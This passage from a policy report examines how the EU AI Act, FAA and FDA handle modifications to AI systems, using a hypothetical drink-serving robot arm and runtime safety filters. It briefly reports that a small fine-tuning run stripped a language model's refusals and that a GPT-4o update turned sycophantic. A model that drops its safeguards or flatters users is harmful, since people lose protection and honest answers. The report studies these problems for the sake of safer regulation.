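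The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification should settle some of these questions, but they have probably not been published yet. In the Act's text as amended in July 2026, *Article 96* (European Commission) requires these guidelines but sets no deadline. In May 2026, after missing a February deadline, the Commission released draft guidelines on a related subject, classifying systems as high-risk (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up of the Act's progress from 24 November, covers a new draft template for impact assessments but does not mention the substantial modification guidelines.

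Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Companies that follow such standards can presume that they comply with the corresponding requirements. Without the standards, it is harder to decide whether a tuned system still complies, and therefore whether the tuning is a substantial modification.

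### A recruitment tool and a hospital

Schnurr uses invented cases to show where the AI Act's test becomes hard to apply. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its staff later use the system to choose employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance data, and add a feature that analyses videos of candidates. If the vendor did not anticipate or assess these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, because they alter the system's purpose, data and functions.

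The case is harder if the retailer keeps the original purpose and data but changes the scoring weights through an interface that the vendor provides and lowers the score needed for the shortlist. These weights set how much each criterion counts in the ranking, and are not the internal numbers of a neural network. Suppose one applicant scores 8 for experience and 5 on a skills test, and another scores 5 and 9. If experience counts for 70% and the test for 30%, the first applicant leads by 7.1 to 6.2. With the percentages reversed, the second leads by 7.8 to 5.9. The retailer can therefore change who gets an interview without changing any code or doing any training.

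The vendor did not necessarily foresee the change just because it built the interface. It may have checked for discrimination only at the default weights, and that test might not reveal that increasing the importance of experience could disadvantage people who took time off to raise children. The developers in the first section handled this better with their feeding robot by limiting each setting to a range chosen with safety in mind.

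Schnurr does not resolve this variant, or the cases where the retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications or the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. CERRE wants the Commission to resolve such cases with criteria and examples. Its proposed list of changes that could affect compliance includes fine-tuning on different data and further training on new human feedback, so preference tuning would at least need a closer look.

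The hospital case involves four systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more caution for patients that A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients afterwards and raises an alarm if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm thresholds for A's high-risk patients.
- System D helps to allocate beds, partly on the basis of C's estimates.

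A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose A rates patients as high-risk above 10%, and the update lowers an 80-year-old's score from 12% to 8%. C now gives this patient a looser threshold, although C's vendor chose the thresholds for A's old scores. The alarm may therefore come later, even though the patient is no healthier than before.

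Nobody has changed C, so on an ordinary reading of the definition it has not undergone a substantial modification. The FAA committee's proposed method for aircraft would identify the problem, because C would count as indirectly affected. Schnurr identifies the gap but does not settle how to locate a modification that arises from the interaction, or who should be responsible for it. A home robot could have the same problem if one company updated its speech recognition after another had tested its movements with the old version.

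Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE states that these members are not responsible for the paper's contents and that the views are the author's own. One of the paper's recommendations, that routine changes should normally fall outside the definition, would benefit companies that frequently update AI systems. That is a reason to examine the recommendation carefully, but not to dismiss the cases, which show risks that the companies' own updates can create.

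### Counting compute for general-purpose models

A different rule applies to general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models that other companies build products on. Providers of these models have duties whether or not anyone uses the models for a high-risk purpose. According to CERRE's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model may take on these duties as a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk that the most capable models pose).

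To make this easier to apply, the Commission chose a numerical indicator. A modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the threshold is instead a third of a fixed figure, which is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for others.

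The Commission reasoned that modifications on this scale should change a model enough to justify treating the modifier as a new provider. It did not want to impose the duties on everyone who fine-tunes a model. Computation is also a convenient measure because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that a company can estimate before it starts.

As a measure of lost safety, the number is almost useless. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on just 100 everyday examples was enough to make Llama-3.1-8B answer most harmful requests unsafely. A common estimate of training computation is:

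operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens processed

Tuning did not change the number of weights, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. Meta trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens, and the threshold is about 5 trillion. If the 100 examples averaged 200 tokens, five passes through them would come to 100,000 tokens. The threshold is about 50 million times that.

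The count can also mislead in the other direction. A company might use a great deal of computation to teach a model a new language without making it more dangerous. Some changes, such as merging the weights of existing models, need hardly any training computation.

The Commission could fairly reply that it chose the threshold to identify new providers of general-purpose models, not unsafe models. Losing refusals does not necessarily make a model more general or capable. But the guidelines also refer to systemic risk, and the threshold is weakest for fine-tuning that removes a highly capable model's refusals, because this could raise that risk with very little computation.

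A company that stays below the threshold can still have duties under the rules for high-risk systems. For instance, if it turns a general chatbot into a tool that filters job applicants, the new purpose makes the tool high-risk even if the company hasn't changed any weights. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment for a defined purpose, so there is no approved baseline to compare a tuned version against.

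### Choosing a technique to avoid the label

A company might use the legal definitions to choose changes to its system that avoid a new assessment. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines such behaviour as "avoision", which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Because breaking the law outright can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, companies may be tempted to find a lawful way around it.

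In one of Yew and colleagues' historical examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to cause mutations instead. The plants had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified. The researchers acknowledge little evidence so far of companies doing the same with the AI Act, so their argument rests mainly on incentives and on what has happened under other laws.

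The risk that manufacturers will avoid a new assessment is greatest if the rules classify tuning techniques as substantial or insubstantial changes. CERRE suggests lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, modelled partly on EU guidance that sorts software changes to medical devices into significant and non-significant. Such lists would save companies time and make decisions more consistent. But if full fine-tuning were listed as substantial and small adapters as insubstantial, a manufacturer could switch to adapters to avoid a new assessment, even though Guo and colleagues found that adapters can also make a model much less safe.

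People also disagree about what a modifier has changed. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear and consistent boundary between an AI model and the system around it. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, such as the interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under that definition, fine-tuning would seem to change the model, and a new prompt would seem to change only the system. A company that wanted to avoid duties attached to the model would then have a reason to use prompts or stored memories instead of fine-tuning wherever they worked.

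The AI Act's main definition largely avoids this problem because it covers any unforeseen "change to an AI system" with the relevant effects, whether the provider changed weights, a prompt or a filter. The FAA's old rule against judging software changes by lines of code had the same advantage. CERRE also warns that numerical thresholds should not favour one technology over another, and recommends the method used in draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test there is whether an update creates new threats or changes the likelihood or impact of known ones. The Commission has since published guidance on that law (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

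Companies could also keep each change too small to count as a substantial modification. Unlike the rules for aircraft and railways, the AI Act has no explicit rule for adding changes together, although its definition of substantial modification refers back to the *initial* assessment. CERRE proposes checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, but it acknowledges the extra cost and doesn't specify how often to check. The drink-serving arm became dangerous in about four rounds of tuning, and a robot that trains every week could go through 52 rounds before a yearly check.

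## Can changes be approved before users make them?

A regulator can approve a range of changes, or a procedure for making them, in advance instead of reviewing every change. Aviation regulators do this for some software that airlines alter themselves, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does it for medical devices. The aviation scheme limits what the user can alter, while the FDA's scheme sets tests that each new version must pass. The EU AI Act's exception for planned learning has a similar aim, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give beforehand.

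### Software that airlines may modify

User-modifiable software is a component that an aircraft operator may change within approved limits without a new review. An airline might use it to choose which engine readings a system stores for maintenance staff. The 2017 edition of the FAA's software guidelines sets out the conditions. The FAA has since cut most of the guidelines' chapters, so the 2017 text is a better guide to how the scheme works than to current procedure. EASA, the European regulator, covers the subject under nearly the same headings in its proposed memorandum, *Software Aspects of Certification* (2011).

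The main condition is that a user's change must not affect safety margins, what the aircraft can do, the crew's workload or any software that the user may not modify. If it does, or if it goes outside the pre-approved range, the software loses its user-modifiable status and the change needs design approval.

The manufacturer has to build the system so that users can't break this condition:

- **Protection:** The barrier around the rest of the software must withstand both accidents and deliberate tampering, and it can't rely on the user following instructions. The means of modification that the manufacturer supplies must be the only one. If the barrier is itself software, developers must build it to the highest assurance level in the system, even if the part that users edit is trivial.
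- **Displayed data:** If pilots see information that comes from modifiable software, the display must normally label it "advisory data only". The label must come from software that the user cannot change, and pilots should be able to check the information against another source.
- **Performance parameters:** Changes to data that the crew use to work out the aircraft's performance need the regulator's approval, even if the display labels the data as advisory.
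- **Tools:** If a software tool keeps users within the limits, the regulator must approve the plans for controlling its versions, its use and its verification. A later change to the tool may mean qualifying it again.

An airline that makes a change also takes responsibility for testing and documenting it. Unlike an airline's engineers, most owners of home robots cannot do this work.

These conditions would work for the feeding robot in the first section, whose users choose named settings while a separate check rejects values outside the permitted range. They would rule out most fine-tuning of a control policy, because the same weights control many behaviours and there is no boundary between those behaviours for a barrier to protect.

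The conditions on displays and tools matter for robots too. If the tuned network also estimates the distance to the owner's face, the manufacturer can't rely on that estimate to enforce a distance limit, because tuning could bring the arm closer and make the estimate wrong at the same time. The program that turns the owner's choices into weights is also a tool in the FAA's sense. By the same logic, a manufacturer that updated this program would have to recheck that it holds tuning within the limits.

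### What a tested band leaves out

The FAA's example of a minor change in an earlier section was a new gain within a range that the developer had already tested. Approving changes within a tested range is the simplest kind of advance approval, because the evidence exists before anyone makes the change. But it depends on how the developer tested the range. Testing only the two ends is enough if the hazard rises or falls steadily between them. For example, stopping distance rises steadily with speed, so a drink-serving arm that stops in time at 0.25 metres per second will also stop in time at 0.15.

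Spilling, however, can be worse in the middle of the speed band than at either end. The liquid in a mug 8 centimetres wide rocks from side to side about 3.4 times a second. If a slight flaw in the arm's drive jolts the mug every 5 centimetres (an illustrative figure), the number of jolts per second is the speed divided by 0.05 metres. At 0.10 metres per second the mug gets 2 jolts a second, and at 0.25 it gets 5, neither of which matches the rocking. At 0.17 metres per second it gets 3.4, so each jolt adds to the movement left by the last one, and a hot drink may spill. An engineer who tested only the two ends of the band would miss this risk.

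Changes are harder to approve in advance when users can combine them. The FAA gives special attention to trims, which are small adjustments to how equipment behaves. Where several trims may affect safety, testing each one through its whole range is generally not enough, because some combinations may be unacceptable. Five trims with ten settings each take 50 tests if tested one at a time, but they have 100,000 combinations. Testing every combination is usually impossible, so the FAA generally accepts only verified sets of values.

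Where engineers understand how two quantities interact, they can approve a formula instead of two separate bands. With the reaction time and braking assumed in an earlier section, and 0.10 metres to spare after an emergency stop, the rule for the arm is:

0.2 × speed + speed² / 2 + 0.10 ≤ distance from the face

| Closest distance (m) | Highest speed the rule allows (m/s) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | about 0.17 |
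| 0.20 | about 0.29 |
| 0.30 | about 0.46 |

The formula gives the owner more choice than two fixed limits and still excludes the dangerous combination of a fast arm and a short distance. But it covers only stopping. A manufacturer would need another limit for the force of an accidental touch. A heavy mug might also make the arm brake more slowly, in which case the formula would have to include the weight of the load as a third quantity. Bands and formulas work well when there are only a few measurable quantities and engineers already understand how each one affects the hazard.

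### The FDA's change control plans

Medical device makers have a strong reason to want changes approved in advance. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 the FDA had approved 1,678 devices through its strictest route, and that their makers had submitted 53,315 supplements for later changes, or about 32 per device.

Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to the FDA to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plans are optional, as FDA staff explained in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025).

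The FDA published its detailed advice for AI devices in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The 2025 edition kept the title and the three-part structure. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises that structure for manufacturers. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows what each part does. In it, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable.

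The **description of modifications** lists the planned changes, which should be few, specific and testable. Here the manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data so that it gives fewer false alarms.

The **modification protocol** sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. In the example, false alarms must fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that the software detects) must stay within a set margin of the original device's. Comparing every version with the original device guards against small changes adding up over successive updates. The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with the one before it, and checking that features the update was not meant to change still meet their specifications. If a version fails for reasons related to the plan, the manufacturer must record the failure and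 leave that change out.

The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how each change affects the others, and the combined effect of making them all.

### What falls outside a plan

In the FDA's example, retraining unexpectedly enables the software to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer still can't advertise this ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A skin-lesion program may run on more smartphones if their cameras meet the specifications in its plan, but it may not switch to heat-sensing cameras or start advising patients directly. Similarly, if a drink-serving arm turned out to be good at spooning soup, its manufacturer couldn't advertise that ability without a new application.

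A change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't make it the way the plan describes. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it as intended but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, so it needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan without a new application may be selling the device illegally. Most changes to the plan itself also need the FDA's authorisation, so a company can't relax a test after its product fails.

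*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions against treating a plan as blanket permission to let the model learn autonomously or to replace it without restriction. The FDA allows for devices that learn continuously, but the manufacturer has to define the limits of that learning.

### Changes for one site or one patient

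A plan must state whether every device will receive the same change, and whether a person or the software will put it into effect. For the drink-serving arm, there are four possibilities:

| | Every arm changes in the same way | Each arm changes differently |
|---|---|---|
| A person releases the change | The manufacturer tests an update and sends it to all owners | A technician checks one owner's tuned version and installs it |
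| Software releases the change | All arms install an update once it passes automatic tests | Each arm trains on its owner's choices and adopts the result |

Preference tuning normally belongs in the bottom right-hand cell, which contains the changes that are hardest to approve. The FDA will consider automatic changes but notes that they add complexity, and suggests that manufacturers define boundaries for them. If changes differ between devices, the plan must explain which local conditions justify the difference.

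The FDA mentions individual patients as a possible reason for such differences, but its only worked example is the ventilator software, which the manufacturer retrains for a group of patients at particular sites. There seems to be no public example of an authorised plan that lets a device adapt to a single patient.

One difficulty is finding suitable test data. The FDA expects a manufacturer to test a model on data that was not used to train it, generally from several other sites. A hospital can supply data from many patients, but a home robot's owner is one person. If the owner coughs twice a month, the robot will have about two dozen examples after a year, and the manufacturer would have to divide them between training and testing. The manufacturer can add recordings of other people, but those won't show whether tuning has made the robot worse at recognising this owner's cough.

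### How manufacturers use the plans

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Carvalho counted 15 AI devices with plans by the end of 2024, so most of the 43 probably received theirs in 2025. Dabek and colleagues think the low use may be a missed opportunity and that manufacturers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

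Public information about the plans is incomplete. Dabek and colleagues found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, a way of notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 devices with plans in data up to April 2026. Most of the planned changes involved retraining on new data, working with more equipment or optimising the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or set a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans, which the FDA sees, may contain more. A robot manufacturer looking for a model to copy would still find little public detail on monitoring, the part of a plan that a robot that changes every week would need most.

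At least one manufacturer has used its plan for a substantial update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The manufacturer also did not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and checked that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients. This is good evidence that a plan can work for a retrained neural network, but it covers a single update that the manufacturer prepared and tested centrally. An owner who tunes a robot at home produces a new version each time, and nobody is there to study the results.

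### Why limits on the weights don't work

A manufacturer might try to extend the aviation approach to fine-tuning by allowing each weight to change only slightly. The robot could quickly check that its weights were within this limit, but the manufacturer could infer very little from the result about how the robot will behave.

The LoRA example in the first section had 65,536 trainable numbers for a single layer. Even if each could take only its lowest or highest permitted value, the number of combinations would have almost 20,000 digits. No test programme could cover a meaningful share of them, and engineers don't have a formula like the one for stopping distance to predict how the untested combinations would behave.

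A limit on the size of a change also ignores its direction. The adapter adds BAx to the layer's output. If every number in B changes sign, the adapter adds −BAx instead, which is the same size. If the original adapter made the arm slightly more likely to pause when its owner coughs, the reversed one would probably make it less likely, yet both would pass the same limit. A size limit can also reject a change that doesn't affect behaviour. For example, an engineer can reorder the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, and get very different weights with identical behaviour.

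A small change to a policy can change the robot's action when two actions have nearly equal scores. Suppose the policy scores "pause" at 0.51 and "continue" at 0.49, and acts on the higher score. Moving 0.02 from "pause" to "continue" makes the arm continue towards the face.

A plan for preference tuning therefore has to limit behaviour. The FDA's approach fits this better than the aviation approach because the manufacturer tests each version after training, however its weights have changed. But those tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to include, which is why OpenAI's checks on the GPT-4o update missed sycophancy.

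Preference tuning also lacks an objective standard of correctness, which medical software often has. A manufacturer can compare a patient monitor's alarms with what happened to the patients, but an owner's choice between two hand-overs shows only which one the owner liked. The pass marks therefore have to come from the original safety case, and the owner's satisfaction should not make up for a failed safety test.

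### A sample plan for the drink-serving arm

The plan below is for the hypothetical arm from the first section and uses the arm's original limits near the person. All figures are illustrative. In this example, the original approval also covered speeds up to 0.50 metres per second when the arm is more than 0.60 metres from anyone.

| Part of the plan | Rule |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Once a week, the software may train an adapter on one owner's choices between hand-overs. The adapter may change the arm's speed, its path and the side from which it approaches. |
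| Outside the plan | New tasks, a different regular user, a new gripper, a new base model, or any change to the limits or tests |
| Limits near the person | Speed of 0.10 to 0.25 m/s; at least 0.30 m from the face; cup tilted by no more than 10 degrees; contact force no higher than in the original approval |
| Simulation test | 3,000 hand-overs with speeds, distances, cup weights and seating positions drawn from the whole permitted range, including the extremes. The arm must stay within every limit. |
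| Behaviour test | 300 scenes, chosen at random from a large hidden collection, in which a person coughs, turns away or has not yet gripped the cup. The arm must pause or keep hold of the cup in every scene. |
| Home test | 20 hand-overs with a cup of cold water and nobody within reach. Sensors that tuning can't affect measure speed, distance and tilt. |
| Comparison | The software compares each version's results with those of the approved version and the previous week's version. |
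| Failure | The software discards the update and records why. After two failures in a row, tuning stops until the manufacturer has investigated. |
| Rollback | If the arm touches a face, breaks a limit or lets go of a cup too early, it stops. It then removes the adapter, checks that its weights match the approved version and repeats the home test before serving again. Tuning stays off until the manufacturer has found the cause. |

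Under this plan, the arm in the running example would never have reached 0.40 metres per second near its owner, because the first update, to 0.28, would have failed. The arm may still learn to move faster when it is farther away, which could save the owner some time. Covering 0.60 metres at 0.50 metres per second instead of 0.25 saves 1.2 seconds. The plan would not satisfy someone who wants the last part of the movement to be faster, and the manufacturer would need a new approval to offer that.

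The simulation test samples values from the whole range because testing only the extremes would miss hazards like the rocking mug. That hazard would appear in simulation only if the simulator modeled both the liquid and the flaw in the drive, so the home test uses real water.

The limit on repeated failures exists because an unsafe version can pass by luck. If each faulty version has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five will pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Over 52 weekly attempts, it is more than 99%. Choosing new scenes each time also makes it harder for tuning to fit one particular set of tests. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent a similar problem when they reuse test data.

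The FDA asks whether a manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for rolling back to an earlier version. The sample plan restores the approved version rather than last week's, which may contain the same fault in a milder form. Removing an adapter is quick, but it doesn't reverse harm the robot has already caused, such as a burn.

The behaviour test is the weakest part of the plan. If the arm passes all 300 scenes, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of scenes like those in the collection. A 1% failure rate may be too high for an arm that holds hot tea near someone's face, and the owner may cough in a way that none of the recordings captured. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the arm would have to pass all of about 3,000 scenes. The manufacturer could run that many by computer every week, but people would first have to act out or record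 enough coughs, turns and fumbled grips to make the scenes realistic.

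## Can a fixed safety layer remove the need to retest?

A manufacturer could skip much of this testing if the arm's safety did not depend on the tuned policy. One way is to add a runtime safety layer, a separate component that owners cannot tune. It checks the policy's actions while the robot operates and alters or blocks unsafe ones. If the layer keeps every action within safe limits whatever the policy outputs, the manufacturer can verify the layer once and let owners change the policy as they like.

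A fixed safety layer is the best argument for letting users customise freely, because engineers would have to verify a small, unchanging program instead of a large network that changes every week. Aviation already relies on such a barrier around the software that airlines may modify. *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots* (Strawn and Sokol, 2023) proposes that regulators draw on similar methods for robots that move among pedestrians.

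A demonstration described in *Handling change during operation*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, also gives the argument some practical support. A manufacturing robot shared its workspace with people. Once the team had built the safety rules into the robot correctly, the rules protected the operator even in conditions the safety analysis had not considered, although the robot then worked less efficiently.

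### Speed, distance and force limits

Industrial robots already have fixed safety functions. The first part of ISO 10218, the main standard for these robots, includes functions that monitor the robot's speed and limit its stopping time and distance (ISO, 2025). Two more are for robots that work close to people. Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the robot as someone approaches. Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, but only gently.

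Separation monitoring depends on a calculated distance. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* gives the formula, which in words is:

protective distance = person's movement + robot's movement while it reacts + robot's braking distance + margins for reach and sensor error

The earlier braking calculations for the drink-serving arm assumed that the person's face stays still. At its approved speed of 0.25 metres per second, the arm takes 0.2 seconds to react and 0.25 seconds to brake. If the person leans forward at 0.5 metres per second (illustrative, like the arm's other figures), the face moves 0.225 metres in that time and the arm moves 0.08 metres. The total is just over 0.30 metres, which uses up the whole approved distance before any margin for sensor error. An arm that has to bring a cup close to someone therefore can't rely on separation alone and also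 needs a force limit.

These functions do not make a robot safe for every use. ISO stresses that engineers can validate an application as collaborative, but not the robot by itself. If the owner replaces a plastic cup with a fork, the force limit stays the same but contact becomes more dangerous.

The standard also assumes a workplace with working adults and no members of the public. Its second part excludes consumer products, service robots, healthcare and aids for people with physical impairments (ISO, 2025). A manufacturer could copy the safety functions into a home robot, but the standard would not cover that robot. The closest standard is ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots for users of any age or capability (ISO, 2014). The draft mentioned in the first section is due to replace it.

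### Handing over to a trusted controller

The Simplex design uses two controllers and a monitor. The learned policy normally moves the robot. If the monitor detects that the robot is about to leave the safe region, it hands control to a much simpler controller, which might only brake and hold the cup level. Engineers verify the monitor, the simple controller and the switch between controllers, so they don't have to trust the policy to avoid the hazards these parts cover.

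The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent the accident. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm needs 0.08 metres to stop, so to keep it 0.30 metres from the face, the monitor must switch by the time the arm is 0.38 metres away. At the tuned speed of 0.40 metres per second, the arm needs 0.16 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch by 0.46 metres.

For more complicated movements, engineers can calculate the set of states from which no control action can keep the robot out of a forbidden area. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for a wheeled robot and allows for disturbances, such as tyre friction, that the model of the robot's motion leaves out. An ordinary planner drives the robot while it is outside this set, and a safety controller takes over at the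 edge.

Stopping is not always safe. Fogliazza and colleagues observed the most dangerous situations during and after emergency states, such as when the robot stopped while carrying a load in an area where a person might be. The rules were conservative, so most of these emergencies followed harmless interactions. A drink-serving arm that freezes with a hot cup in front of its owner creates a similar hazard, especially if the owner tries to push the arm away.

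### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function can slow a robot gradually instead of taking over at the last moment. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x (its position and surroundings, for example) that is at least 0 in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. The safety layer then allows only actions that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −a·h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and a is a positive constant. The robot may reduce h quickly while h is large, but the permitted rate of decrease approaches zero as h does. Even if h always falls at the maximum permitted rate, it follows h(0)·e^(−at), which never reaches zero. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one, as long as it can always carry out a permitted action. The layer leaves the policy's action unchanged if it satisfies the rule and otherwise substitutes the closest action that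 does.

For the drink-serving arm, let d be the distance to the face and h = d − 0.30. If the face stays still, h decreases at the speed of the arm's approach, so the rule becomes:

approach speed ≤ a × (d − 0.30)

Suppose that a is 1 per second and the tuned policy requests 0.40 metres per second all the way in. (A separate rule would enforce the approved speed limit of 0.25. The example leaves it out to keep the sums simple.)

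| Distance from the face (m) | h (m) | Highest speed allowed (m/s) | Speed of the arm (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arm cannot cross the limit, no matter how the owner has tuned the policy. But it takes about 3.7 seconds to move from 0.70 to 0.31 metres, compared with 1 second at the policy's commanded speed. An owner who tuned the arm because it was too slow may then want to change the safety layer too.

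Raising a lets the arm keep its speed for longer. If a is 10, the layer does not slow the arm until it is 0.34 metres from the face. To follow the rule from there, the arm would have to slow by 4 metres per second every second, but its brakes can manage only 1. It needs 0.16 metres to stop, so it would come to rest 0.18 metres from the face, closer than the limit allows. The proof fails because it assumes that the arm can change speed instantly. If a is 1, the arm never has to slow by more than 0.4 metres per second every second.

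Engineers can avoid this mistake by including the stopping distance in the definition of safety:

h = d − 0.30 − stopping distance

A state counts as safe only if the arm can still stop in time. At 0.40 metres per second, h is negative at any distance under 0.46 metres.

### Safety filters in experiments

A fixed safety layer's guarantee requires accurate sensing, a correct model of how the robot moves and enough time to act. It covers only hazards that engineers have written as constraints. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, similarly concludes that formal safety checks can give strong guarantees, but only if the criteria, the estimates of the robot's state and the assumptions about its motion match the real task.

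*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a barrier function on π0.5, one of the vision-language-action models in the ManiGuard study. Its system, AEGIS, uses a separate vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle. AEGIS then locates the obstacle in three dimensions and encloses it and the robot's gripper in separate ellipsoids, which the safety layer keeps apart. The paper proves that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system has identified it correctly and the ellipsoids fully enclose both.

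They built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO, in which a simulated arm does household tasks with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path. Over 1,600 attempts, AEGIS prevented most of the collisions, but the arm still hit something in about 31% of attempts. Park, Hong and colleagues later reran AEGIS with fewer attempts per task and added a method for steering around the obstacle and back to the original path (*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

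| System | No collision | Task completed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter (Hu and colleagues) | 17.1% | 57.8% | not reported |
| π0.5 with AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | 68.9% | 67.5% | not reported |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, second study (Park, Hong and colleagues) | 64.7% | 62.8% | 47.2% |
| The same with route guidance (Park, Hong and colleagues) | 69.1% | 65.0% | 49.7% |

The filter also helped the arm finish its tasks, probably because the unfiltered arm often knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. The gain from route guidance is less certain. The percentages are consistent with 320 attempts per system, which would mean route guidance added eight collision-free successes. In one of the four task groups, there were fewer collision-free successes with route guidance than without it.

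Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception. The system sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misjudged its position, or discarded too many of the measured points and underestimated its size. The layer also protects only the gripper, so other parts of the arm could hit things. These failures broke the proof's assumptions, so they don't contradict it. They show that a manufacturer can't treat a mathematical guarantee and a measured collision rate as interchangeable, since the benchmark deliberately puts an obstacle in every scene.

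A speed limit is easier to guarantee than a distance limit because it needs much less perception, even if both are equally simple to write down. A robot can measure its own speed with sensors in its joints, but to keep a set distance from someone's face, it has to find the face.

Moving obstacles make perception harder. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended SafeLIBERO with obstacles that moved for about 1.5 seconds during an attempt. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 76% of attempts without a filter. A filter that recorded the obstacle's exact position only at the start reduced this to 71%. The paper's own filter, KNOWS, updated the positions at every step and reduced it to 27%. People also move during a hand-over, so a filter that looks for a face only at the start would offer little protection.

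KNOWS needed an average of 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step. That average is not enough evidence for a safety function. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that safety standards require engineers to use validated worst-case times and to consider hardware faults.

KNOWS could also fail on a robot that its owner has tuned, because it relies on the policy to identify the object the arm is reaching for. It reads an attention head, a small part of the policy network that indicates which areas of the image matter, and removes the target object from the list of obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues chose the head by testing the policy before tuning. If fine-tuning changed what the head responds to, KNOWS could mistake an obstacle for the target and let the arm hit it. The safety layer would therefore count as affected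 under the rules for impact analysis, even though its code had not changed. If owners are to customise a robot freely, its safety layer must not depend on the policy it supervises for any safety-critical information.

The same question arises when developers build the constraints into the policy's process for generating actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) reports 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO with this approach. Both figures are higher than those for AEGIS, though differences between the studies may account for part of the gap. But the constraints are harder to assess separately, so a manufacturer would need to provide more evidence after each round of tuning.

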